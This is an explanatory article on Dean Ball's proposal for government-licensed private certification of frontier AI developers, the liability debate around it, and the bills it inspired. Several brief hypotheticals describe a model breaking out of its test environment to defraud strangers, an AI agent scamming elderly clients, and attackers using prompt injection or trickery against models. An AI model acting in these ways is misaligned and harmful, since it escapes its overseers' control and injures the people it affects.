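# Dean Ball's proposal for the private governance of AI

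## What did Dean Ball propose, and how would it work?

In 2025, the American policy writer Dean W. Ball proposed a system of private governance for AI, in which private bodies licensed and supervised by a government would oversee AI developers. His proposal was meant for frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A company that chose to join would have to meet a certifying body's safety and security standards and let that body audit it. In return, the law would protect the company from some lawsuits over harm done with its models.

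Ball's proposal followed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required the largest AI developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care against disasters, and would have let the state's attorney general sue for damages. Ball had objected to it. He also thought Congress was unlikely to act soon, and he wanted a law that one state could pass without adding to a patchwork of conflicting state rules. Legislators have since reworked his proposal, first in California's SB 813, and Ball has revised it too.

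When he wrote the proposal, Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and a nonresident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He was also a fellow at Fathom, a new nonprofit working on AI governance. The Fathom post is the most relevant to the proposal because Fathom campaigns for a version of the same scheme. Philanthropy funds Fathom, which takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. In March 2025, Ball disclosed in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the proposal drew on his work for Fathom and that Fathom might pursue state policy on the subject. He added that he had "no role in any political efforts on any legislation" and had not drafted, edited or reviewed any draft bill.

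Later that year Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser on AI. There, according to Big Think's *Dean Ball*, he was the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, before returning to fellowships at the Foundation and Fathom. On July 6, 2026 he moved to OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures. Graves and Bodach (2026) announced the appointment on the Foundation's behalf in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*. Ball told Axios that his new team would work on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. He now works for one of the frontier developers his plan would shield, though he published the plan more than a year before the move.

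### The legal terms

A tort is a wrongful act that injures another person or damages their property, and tort liability is the duty to pay for the harm. In the United States, state courts hear most tort cases, and the rules vary from state to state. If a criminal used an AI model to write software that locked up a hospital's records, and the hospital sued the model's developer, the claim would most likely be for negligence. The hospital would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this kind of harm was reasonably foreseeable. A judge or jury would decide what reasonable care required.

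A safe harbor would stop the hospital's claim outright if the developer met the statute's conditions, which in Ball's scheme means holding a valid certificate. An affirmative defense protects the developer less, because the suit goes ahead and the developer has to raise the defense and prove that it met the conditions. A rebuttable presumption is weaker still, because the court starts by assuming that the developer took reasonable care, but the hospital can win by proving that the developer did not.

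Ball thinks the country governs frontier AI through tort liability by default, and that this is a poor way to do it. Whether a liability shield would make developers any safer than lawsuits do is a separate dispute.

### From essay to framework

Ball first argued for private governance in an essay called "On Private Governance", also in Hyperdimensional. It dates from early 2025, since Ball imagined in it looking back on that year a decade later, and announced the Fathom fellowship that he already held in his March 20 essay. He defined private governance very broadly, as all governing outside formal government, from families to financial markets. He argued that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the safety or reliability of AI systems, and that governments should generally avoid making law to pursue aims they cannot define. In his view, governments are slow for good reason, because they can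 imprison people, and private bodies are freer to experiment because they lack that power. Ball conceded that this meant trusting the AI field, to some extent, to govern itself, and called that a risk worth taking. He left the relation between private bodies and the state for later research.

Ball first set out the licenses, certificates and liability shield in *Putting Private AI Governance into Action*, which the Foundation for American Innovation reposted on March 20, 2025. He gave the fullest account in April in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which compares the scheme with rival proposals and describes its institutions in more detail.

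Much of the design comes from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, whom Ball credits. They proposed licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and Ball relied on their later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their model, the government sets the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It requires every company in the field to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, and it licenses only regulators whose methods achieve those outcomes. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. In principle, they cannot compete by being lenient, because a regulator that misses the public target loses its license.

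Ball makes membership voluntary and, more importantly, leaves out the targets. He suggests that lawmakers could add numerical targets later, once there are enough data on real harms, such as a count of injuries or property losses traceable to covered firms' models. Until then, the government has to judge a certifying body by its technical competence and by whether it has been negligent, both of which are harder to measure than an accident rate. For frontier AI, Ball's design is closer to Hadfield and Clark's than this difference suggests. In the 2026 version of their paper, Hadfield and Clark also start from a general principle when they discuss testing models for help with biological weapons. They require "high confidence" that a model does not add to what terrorists can do, and leave an expert group to interpret that. But even in this example, the government names the harm that the private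 regulator must prevent.

### The seven elements

The core of the scheme, as Ball sets it out in the April paper, has seven parts:

1. A legislature empowers a government commission, the authorizing body, to license private organizations that set AI standards and regulate developers. Applicants need technical and legal credibility and must show that they are independent of the industry.
2. Developers may choose to seek certification. The certifying body publishes technical standards for safety and security, certifies the developers that meet them, and audits each one once a year.
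3. A certified developer receives a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm that others cause by misusing its models.
4. The authorizing body periodically audits each certifying body and decides whether to renew its license.
5. The safe harbor does not apply to a developer whose conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A certifying body can take away a developer's protection for breaking the standards.
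7. The authorizing body can revoke the license of a certifying body that has itself been negligent, for instance by ignoring breaches it knew about.

Under these rules, a developer that was merely careless would keep its protection in court. The certifying body would be responsible for catching ordinary carelessness and could punish it by withdrawing the certificate. A developer could also opt out at any time and face lawsuits again like anyone else, which is why Ball, in the March essay, called the proposal "all upside" for developers.

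Ball narrowed the safe harbor between March and April. The Hyperdimensional essay shields certified developers from "all tort liability in that state", while the paper shields them only from tort liability for user misuse. A visitor who falls at the company's offices can still sue, as can anyone with a claim under a statute, such as civil rights or consumer protection law, and anyone harmed by the developer's own use of a model. As an example of harm from a developer's own use, Ball describes a model that breaks out of its test environment and starts defrauding strangers. He thinks the developer could and likely should be liable for that.

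Ball prefers a full safe harbor because it gives companies the strongest reason to join, but he does not consider it essential. A legislature could limit it to harms below a ceiling, perhaps $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths, and offer only a rebuttable presumption, or nothing, above that. The statute would then need to name a neutral party to estimate the damage before any trial. Alternatively, the legislature could replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption that covers every tort claim, though some companies might then choose not to join. Fathom chose an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury and property damage. Its version is less generous to developers than Ball's because they still have to go to court and prove their case.

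### Who licenses and who certifies

Ball wants the authorizing body to be strong but narrow in scope. In a federal version, officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have fixed seats, and Congress and the president would appoint the other members. In a state version, the attorney general and the heads of the state's public research universities would have fixed seats, and the governor and legislature would appoint the rest, ideally from outside government. Ball would prefer a federal version, because federal agencies know more about AI and one law would cover the whole country, but he designed the scheme so that states could go first.

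The commission could approve or reject applicants, investigate them and the firms they certify, and revoke licenses, but it would have no broad power to make rules. When reviewing an application, it could consider only whether the applicant has the technical ability to carry out the certification it describes, and the harms to prevent would be physical injury and property loss. Ball intends these limits to stop politicians from adding other goals to the licensing requirements. If legislators wanted certifying bodies to police algorithmic bias, for example, they would have to offer developers matching protection under civil rights law.

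Certifying bodies would write the standards, design the tests and decide how to monitor developers. Ball wants the statute to leave the methods largely to them because he thinks AI will change what a regulator can do. A small staff might use AI to generate new tests for models automatically, or set AI agents to monitor a developer's compliance around the clock. He does list some work that frontier governance should encourage, including checks on training data for security flaws, defenses against users who try to trick a model out of its safeguards, and government testing before release. A private body could also pass safety findings between rival developers, who might face antitrust trouble if they shared them directly.

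People who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have often worked for the companies that make them, and may own shares in those companies. Ball suggests that the law could make such staff sell their shares, keep people with recent industry jobs off the boards of certifying bodies, or cap the proportion of staff who come from industry. The commission's routine audits could also check for conflicts of interest. He offers all of these as possibilities, and the seven elements require only "demonstrated independence from industry".

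Ball wants the commission to license several certifying bodies. He argues that a sole regulator tends to accumulate rules and costs because the companies it regulates have no alternative, and that it gives every threatened profession, such as law or medicine, a single office to lobby. Rival bodies could try different methods and serve different parts of the industry, so makers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter, might have their own standards. The scheme would also compete with the courts, since developers who think ordinary tort law is less burdensome would stay out. Ball considers that a fair test of his idea. If one method proved clearly best, legislators could write it into law.

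### Why certify the company

The certifying body examines the whole company. Earlier proposals had targeted individual models, usually based on how much computation was used to train them, and SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. That threshold looked dated within weeks of the bill's veto. OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability by reasoning at length before it answered, and a smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Developers also adjust their models almost weekly, as Ball notes in the April paper, and may come to train them continuously, in which case a certificate for a specific model would soon be out of date.

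Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a company that lets a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, and one that fails to screen its staff for saboteurs. They compare AI developers with banks, where a lapse in procedure can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time, because a drug that has been made and shipped rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does later.

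The two authors suggest that a mandatory law cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball's voluntary scheme needs no such threshold, because developers opt in. Its certifying body may examine everything a developer does with its models, including internal projects, but the safe harbor covers only what outsiders do with them.

### When a certifying body is lax

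If certifying bodies compete, developers may all pick the most lenient one. To discourage this, Ball proposes that when a certifying body loses its license, every developer it has certified loses the safe harbor, including those that did nothing wrong.

Ball works through an invented case in the March essay. Two developers, Ganthropic and BlopenAI, both choose a certifying body called ARO, which some people already suspect of being too lenient. Ganthropic releases a model with a known weakness to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Good fixes exist, but they take a lot of computing power, which Ganthropic is short of. An attacker uses the flaw to steal the data of hundreds of millions of people. Several state attorneys general investigate and find that ARO had informally agreed with Ganthropic to overlook a few problems, and ARO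 loses its license.

BlopenAI loses its protection that same day, though it did nothing wrong. It can apply to another certifying body and regain the protection if it passes, but in the meantime anyone with a tort claim can sue it. Ganthropic loses the same protection and may not recover it, because other certifying bodies would hesitate to risk their own licenses on a company with that record. In the April paper, Ball tells the story again with a Company A and a Company B, and calls the rule a blunt instrument. He says the bluntness is deliberate, because a commission that knows it will hurt innocent firms should revoke a license only for serious misconduct. The threat may not keep developers away from lax certifying bodies.

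The example also fits the broad liability shield Ball proposed in March better than the narrower one he proposed in April. The thief need not be a Ganthropic customer, and Ball refers in the paper sometimes to misuse by customers and sometimes to misuse "by others", so a legislature would have to decide whether the shield covers such an attack. It would also have to decide whether revoking a license exposes a developer to suits over harm done while its certificate was still valid. Ball doesn't address this in either text, though he mentions in passing that Ganthropic might face liability for the theft itself.

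## Would a liability shield make developers safer than lawsuits do?

Ball says that in early 2024 he would not have listed tort liability among the major risks to AI innovation, but a year later he ranked it among the most severe. He also argues that lawsuits are a poor way to make developers careful. His proposal depends on this second claim, because a liability shield that only helped the industry would be hard to justify to the people its products might hurt. There is good support for the view that lawsuits do little to improve safety and sometimes make it worse, but much less for the view that developers would take more care without them.

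### Ball's case against lawsuits

One of Ball's main objections to SB 1047 was that judges and juries would have to settle scientific questions on which leading experts disagree. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay from February 2025, he cites a lawsuit over the weedkiller Roundup as a warning. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after the product soaked him, although the US Environmental Protection Agency rated it an unlikely cause of cancer. Appeals reduced the award to $21 million. The example is less clear-cut than Ball suggests, because the World Health Organization's cancer research agency had classified Roundup's active ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

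Juries also decide few cases. Ball notes that most tort suits are dismissed or settled, and complains that courts therefore produce few precedents. But the fear of a verdict still affects what companies pay to settle. A certifying body would face the same scientific disagreements earlier, because a court can wait until someone has been hurt. An essay published by LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that regulators have to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks in advance, while experts still dispute the estimates.

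Ball argues more persuasively that liability can encourage secrecy. Suppose a developer discovers an unlikely but grave danger that no outside researcher has noticed and that would be expensive to prevent. A negligence claim requires a foreseeable harm, so the developer may do better to say nothing and later tell a court that nobody could have foreseen it. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agrees that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He finds this especially worrying in AI, where everyone else relies on the companies to find the dangers because they have so much of the expertise.

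Ramakrishnan, who wrote with Ball on regulating whole companies, concludes from this instead that negligence liability should stay and that developers should also have a legal duty to investigate their risks, with independent parties empowered to check that they do. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that fail to look for harms or report them. He also points out that companies avoid bad news about their products partly to protect their reputations, and they would still have that motive under a liability shield.

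Tort law also encourages people to sue whoever can pay. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup marketed mainly to Westerners and built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm. Anthropic would not necessarily lose, though. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have narrowly limited even negligence claims over other people's misuse. For instance, they have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driver's licenses. Anthropic would still have to pay its lawyers, and might settle.

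Ball's broadest argument compares AI with the phone network and the power grid. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer misuses electricity. Ball thinks AI needs similar treatment even more, because intelligence is behind almost everything people do, so almost any misuse of it is in some sense foreseeable. He imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything anyone does with intelligence from then on.

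The comparison with phone and power companies supports Ball's case less than he suggests. As he acknowledges, they are among the most heavily regulated businesses in the country, and they cannot opt out as developers could under his scheme. A phone company also has little chance of recognizing fraud during a call, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse and can monitor for suspicious use. Ball makes a similar point earlier in the paper, where he imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day and calls it unjust to leave the whole burden to law enforcement and taxpayers.

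Ball also considers tort law an expensive way to compensate victims. He says victims receive roughly half of the money awarded, compared with 85 percent under the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays people injured by vaccines through an administrative process. His source for the first figure is a Congressional Budget Office study, Beider and Elliott (2003), *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability*. It found that victims receive 46 cents of each dollar spent directly on the tort system, with the rest going to attorneys' fees and insurance expenses. That is a share of total costs, whereas Ball describes it as a share of awards. The study also puts the vaccine program's transaction costs at 15 percent, which matches Ball's second figure. But Beider and Elliott warn that a similar program for other injuries would probably cost more to run, partly because someone would have to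 establish who caused each injury.

Unlike the vaccine program, Ball's scheme has no fund to pay victims. Someone injured through ordinary misuse of a certified developer's model would get nothing from the developer, rather than 46 cents on the dollar.

Beider and Elliott found no conclusive answer to whether the threat of lawsuits prevents injuries. The best US study of punitive damages they could find compared the 46 states that allowed them with the four that did not. It found no evidence that states allowing punitive damages had fewer environmental or safety torts, but with only four states that did not allow them, it could easily have missed an effect.

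### Who could still recover

The shield still allows suits over serious misconduct, breaches of statute and the developer's own use of its models, but it blocks ordinary negligence claims over misuse by others. In an invented case, criminals overseas trick a model into helping them take over factory control systems and wreck $300 million worth of machinery. The developer's safeguards had a gap that a careful company would probably have found, but the developer was not reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The police never catch the criminals. In a second version, the damage comes to $800 million. The developer is uncertified in the first row of the table and certified in the others.

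| Rule | $300 million in damage | $800 million in damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The factory owners can recover if they prove that the developer's carelessness caused the damage. | Same |
| Ball's full safe harbor | The owners get nothing from the developer. | Same |
| Safe harbor with a $500 million ceiling | The owners get nothing from the developer. | The owners can sue. Depending on the statute, they may have to overcome a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. |
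| Rebuttable presumption | The owners can recover if their proof of carelessness overcomes the presumption. | Same |

The owners could lose even under ordinary negligence, because a court might rule that the developer had no duty to protect them from other people's crimes. If they won, they could collect only what the developer could pay.

Ball applies the ceiling to whole incidents, so an $800 million attack would apparently fall entirely outside the safe harbor, while owners who lost $499 million between them would get nothing. The neutral estimate of the damage would therefore matter a great deal to both sides.

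The rebuttable presumption may change less than it seems to, because the person suing in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. The factory owners would have about the same task as before unless the statute demanded unusually strong evidence or let judges dismiss weak claims early.

### What a certificate might not replace

A certified developer has a strong reason to meet the published standards and less reason to look for dangers the standards don't cover. When Ball first published the scheme, a reader objected that companies think more creatively about risk when they will have to pay for bad outcomes. Ball replied that the law could limit protection to a rebuttable presumption for the largest harms, or could make a developer retroactively liable for harm egregious enough that it loses its certificate. The second option would partly settle whether a developer that loses its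 certificate can be sued over earlier harm, but neither version of his proposal includes it.

Ball doubted that either change would help much with catastrophes. A big enough disaster would bankrupt almost any developer outside the largest technology companies, and he argued that managers tend to ignore risks of that size rather than spend money on them. Ramakrishnan partly shares this worry, but his analysis gives a reason to keep negligence. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was, either disaster would take everything the developer owns, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence,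 the developer has a reason to choose the safer release, because doing so might persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

Much of the damage that Ball blames on tort law in his February essay came from strict liability, and he also mentions negligence there as a more lenient alternative. In Ramakrishnan's example where the danger is misuse, the full safe harbor would remove even the limited incentive that liability provides, and the certifying body would have to make up for it. It is hard to prove that a company was reckless about a danger it never looked for, so the exception for recklessness would help less than it appears to and could leave a shielded developer with a legal reason not to look.

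Victims may also go uncompensated. A reader asked Ball about a startup that met all the standards, but whose AI agent scammed elderly clients out of millions of dollars while giving them financial advice. Ball said the outcome would depend on the facts, especially whether the developer had deployed the agent itself or sold it to other companies, and that such an egregious failure would probably indicate malfeasance by the developer. Malfeasance could remove the developer's protection, but the clients would have to prove it. Ordinary carelessness might not remove the protection, though it can cost clients just as much.

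In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball had earlier imagined AI systems negotiating contracts between developers and their business customers, with terms that could compensate injured bystanders. In return, developers would get a shield from tort claims. The licensing scheme keeps a shield but has no equivalent way to compensate bystanders. Compulsory liability insurance would not solve this by itself, because the insurer pays only when its customer is legally liable.

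Another difficulty is that developers would join only if they still feared being sued. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that this gives the scheme's supporters a reason to leave tort law unreformed, though he broadly supports a market-led approach and calls the proposal strong. Ball has compared tort litigation to a casino, in which a few plaintiffs win big and most people with legitimate claims get nothing. Leicht quotes a comment in which Ball rejects the casino, but answers that the scheme would preserve it to push developers into private oversight. Companies working on other new technologies would still face that kind of litigation.

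Leicht thinks legislators might reform liability directly, and the history in Ball's April paper partly supports this. Since the 1980s, many states have capped certain damages, raised their standards for scientific evidence, and given companies a defense when their products met federal standards. Ball credits these reforms with making the system more predictable. He does not appear to have answered Leicht's point about incentives. That point also weakens Ball's claim that the scheme would compete fairly with the courts, because developers have little real choice if lawsuits are as intolerable as he says.

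A company that expects its next model to transform the world may not care about a lawsuit that would take years to resolve, and Leicht suspects that many of the worst outcomes would begin with such a company. He returned to the problem in July 2025, in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, where he argued that private governance mostly acts after the harm is done. That overlooks part of Ball's design, in which certifying bodies set standards and audit developers beforehand. But a certifying body can't stop a release, and the threat of losing a certificate would do little to deter a company that has stopped worrying about lawsuits.

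Governments can intervene before a release, and Leicht worries that they will lose the expertise to do it if private bodies take over the routine work. He would allow private governance only alongside serious investment in the state's capacity. Before the Dispatch essay, Ball had written that he doubted Congress would pay for that capacity. He pointed to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which lacks money and modern computers even though its work often wins support from both parties.

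Leicht also asks what happens once a government treats AI as a strategic asset. Officials might exempt the most important models from private oversight because they did not trust a private body with secrets or did not want audits to slow development. Favored developers would then escape standards that their competitors had to meet. If officials instead required certifying bodies to have costly security, fewer new bodies could enter the market, and the government would have more say over which survived. Ball does not answer this concern in his writing on the scheme. People harmed by a developer's own secret project could still sue, but they would first have to find out that it existed.

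## What have legislatures and Ball made of the idea since?

California lawmakers took up the idea within days of Ball's March 2025 essay. Their first bill, SB 813, gave companies broader protection than Ball proposed in April, but the law that came out of it in September 2026 gives them hardly any. Summaries of the bill describe the effect of certification variously as immunity, an affirmative defense or a rebuttable presumption, partly because the text changed so often.

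### SB 813 in 2025

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. On March 26, he replaced that text with a scheme for certifying AI. The new version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), directed the state attorney general to designate one or more "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs, for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing AI products and handling dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The attorney general would judge the plan but could not change it.

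This version of the bill gave an affirmative defense to anyone sued for personal injury or property damage caused by an AI product. The defendant would win by proving that an MRO had certified the product at the time of the injury. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The liability protection in Ball's April paper covered only misuse by others and had wider exceptions. The bill also covered all AI products, whereas Ball had written for a few frontier developers.

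It did settle a question Ball had left open. The certificate had to be valid when the injury happened, so a developer that lost it later would apparently keep its defense against claims over that injury.

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected strongly to the defense. Their analysis for an April 29 hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called it "near total immunity", since a defendant would need to prove little more than that it had a certificate. It gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The company would also have a reason not to look for problems, because anything it found might help to prove intent.

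Business groups and lawyers for injured people opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no clear meaning, and that the attorney general's office was the wrong place to look for technical expertise. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards. They saw no reason for injured people to lose their claims if an MRO's standards were inadequate. Three advocacy groups pointed out that the attorney general would have to designate at least one MRO even if no applicant was good enough.

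Fathom was the bill's sponsor, which in California means the outside group that promotes a bill. It told the committee that only a handful of organizations, itself included, were likely to qualify as MROs.

McNerney agreed to amendments, and the committee passed the bill 10–0. The amended version, dated May 1, replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had used reasonable care. Businesses that only used the product lost their protection. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it. Certification would therefore have changed little, because plaintiffs already need such evidence to prove negligence. The amendments also required MROs to certify individual models and applications instead of companies, which Ball had argued against.

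The bill then went to the California Senate Appropriations Committee, whose *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill's legal protection both as a rebuttable presumption and as "a shield against liability". Staff could not estimate what it would cost the state to designate MROs. They also thought the presumption might lead to more lawsuits, and more complicated ones, although it was meant to reduce the risk of litigation. The committee held the bill for the rest of the year.

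### The 2026 rewrites

McNerney amended the bill again on January 5, 2026. Under the new version, the state's Government Operations Agency would set up a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) in place of MROs. IVOs could still certify AI products and withdraw certificates, but a certificate would apparently no longer have any effect in court. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no protection from lawsuits among the bill's provisions. Its section on costs still mentions the rebuttable presumption, but that passage repeats the estimate from the previous May and still refers to MROs.

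TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the new framework "lacks clear incentives". The Appropriations Committee still released the bill 5–2 on January 22, and FastDemocracy's *SB 813* records that the full Senate passed it 31–7 on January 27.

By June the commission had become quite different from Ball's authorizing body. Ball had wanted certifying bodies to write their own standards and compete over them, but the commission would write the standards itself. A minimum standard would establish whether an AI system met the requirements of California law, and an advanced standard would establish whether it went well beyond them. IVOs would specialize in the advanced standards, and outside experts could only submit advanced standards for the commission to evaluate. Two of the commission's seven members would come from AI businesses. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people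 could know enough about healthcare, finance, transportation and all the other fields where people use AI.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) helps explain why the bill shifted from rewarding developers to qualifying auditors. California legislators had included independent audits in several AI bills, including an early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, but none of the audit requirements had become law. Industry groups had argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common procedures or rules of conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was that there was no agreed way to decide who may audit AI systems and by what standards.

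A companion bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a state registry of AI auditors. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, announced that the two legislators were amending their bills to work together, with SB 813 supplying the standards. The June version of SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 also passed, but the final version dropped that condition. On July 1, AB 1405 was still on the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, a list of bills held back because of their cost.

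OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 813, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed it. The bill passed the Assembly 67–6 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and no senator voted against the final text. Governor Newsom signed it on September 9.

### The law as signed

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, omits the commission and its two tiers of standards. It gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, as Ball wanted, and the agency considers their technical expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. A developer may pay the IVO that assesses it, as long as the fee is reasonable and does not depend on the result. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and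 on any relevant changes to its funding.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary and says the law takes effect on January 1. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The text does not mention certificates and sets no deadline for the agency to designate its first IVO.

Its effect on lawsuits comes from a sentence that the Assembly privacy committee proposed in July. If someone sues over harm done by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The factory owners in the earlier example, whose machinery criminals wrecked with a model's help, could still sue the developer for negligence. The developer could cite an audit as evidence that it had taken care, but the court would not have to presume that it had. The owners could answer that the audit was superficial, or that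 the developer had ignored the auditor's warnings.

This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do. The sentence also applies to any audit that follows such a standard, whoever performed it, so an IVO's designation adds nothing specific in court. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

Fathom remained the sponsor of SB 813, although the law lacks the affirmative defense in Fathom's own model. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market in which government sets outcome-based safety standards and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". That model restores the public targets that Hadfield and Clark had proposed and Ball had left out. SB 813 has no such targets, and it offers developers much less legal clarity than either of its 2025 versions.

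### Other states

Connecticut's SB 5 is more cautious, with a pilot of up to five IVOs, and Virginia has opted for a study. Opposing SB 813, TechNet cited the Connecticut pilot and an IVO proposal in Ohio, HB 628, as signs of a growing patchwork of state rules that might be technically incompatible. Ball had designed his scheme partly to avoid a patchwork. Making certification voluntary reduces the problem, because a developer can ignore a state's scheme, but a developer that wanted legal protection in several states might have to satisfy several certifying bodies.

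Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the company's own published safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and the governor signed it in July 2026. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

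### The federal bills

Two members of Congress have moved in the same direction. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported its release on June 4 and a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

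Under the draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and could suspend or revoke their licenses. Large frontier developers would have to retain an IVO twice a year and give it access to staff and unredacted records. The IVO would check whether the developer was complying with the law and had an adequate safety framework. The Center would review the results and could refer a case to the US attorney general.

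Obernolte and Trahan turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23. It splits the two checks between companies of different sizes. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a "large" frontier developer took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested $1 billion in a single year, so the bill covers somewhat smaller companies than they proposed but reserves its strictest audits for much larger ones.

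The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) explains the difference between the two duties. A large developer must hire an auditor to certify that it follows its own published framework. A very large developer must also have a licensed IVO assess whether the framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. Suppose a company promises to test its models for help with biological weapons, but chooses a test that almost any model would pass. An auditor could truthfully certify that the company had run the test, even though an IVO could find that the test was useless.

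The bill gives developers a strong reason to cooperate without promising them protection from lawsuits. It sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The US attorney general could seek these penalties, as could state attorneys general who opt in to receive developers' reports.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported a senior OpenAI executive's endorsement of the measure in September. Ball was working for OpenAI by then.

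LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee session in September to amend it. On September 17, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill from the summer had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was still not law in early December 2026.

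### Ball's 2026 version

The Foundation for American Innovation posted Ball's essay *What Should Be Done* on June 26, 2026, ten days before he joined OpenAI. The essay also appeared in Hyperdimensional. Ball wrote that the proposal was his own and did not represent OpenAI's views.

In 2025 Ball had offered private governance mainly as an alternative to lawsuits, but now he was more worried about the federal government. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a nominally voluntary testing program for frontier models. The administration then revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT 5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. Ball agreed with the administration that the dangers were real, but he called this a licensing regime in all but name and complained that nobody, including the officials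 who gave approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it.

Ball's solution starts with the safety frameworks that developers already publish, as California, New York and Illinois require. He would make publishing them a federal requirement and have private auditors test whether developers follow them. The auditors would also examine how each company governs its use of AI to build more powerful AI, which a published document cannot show on its own. In the 2025 version, the certifying body would have published its own standards from the start. Ball now expects common standards to emerge after a few years of audits, and is neutral about whether private bodies or a government agency should eventually write them.

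Ball still prefers private bodies to a government inspectorate. They could pay technical experts far more than the civil service does, buy computing power quickly and experiment with continuous audits run partly by AI. Foreign governments might also trust them more than a US agency, which could spare American developers some duplicate regulation abroad.

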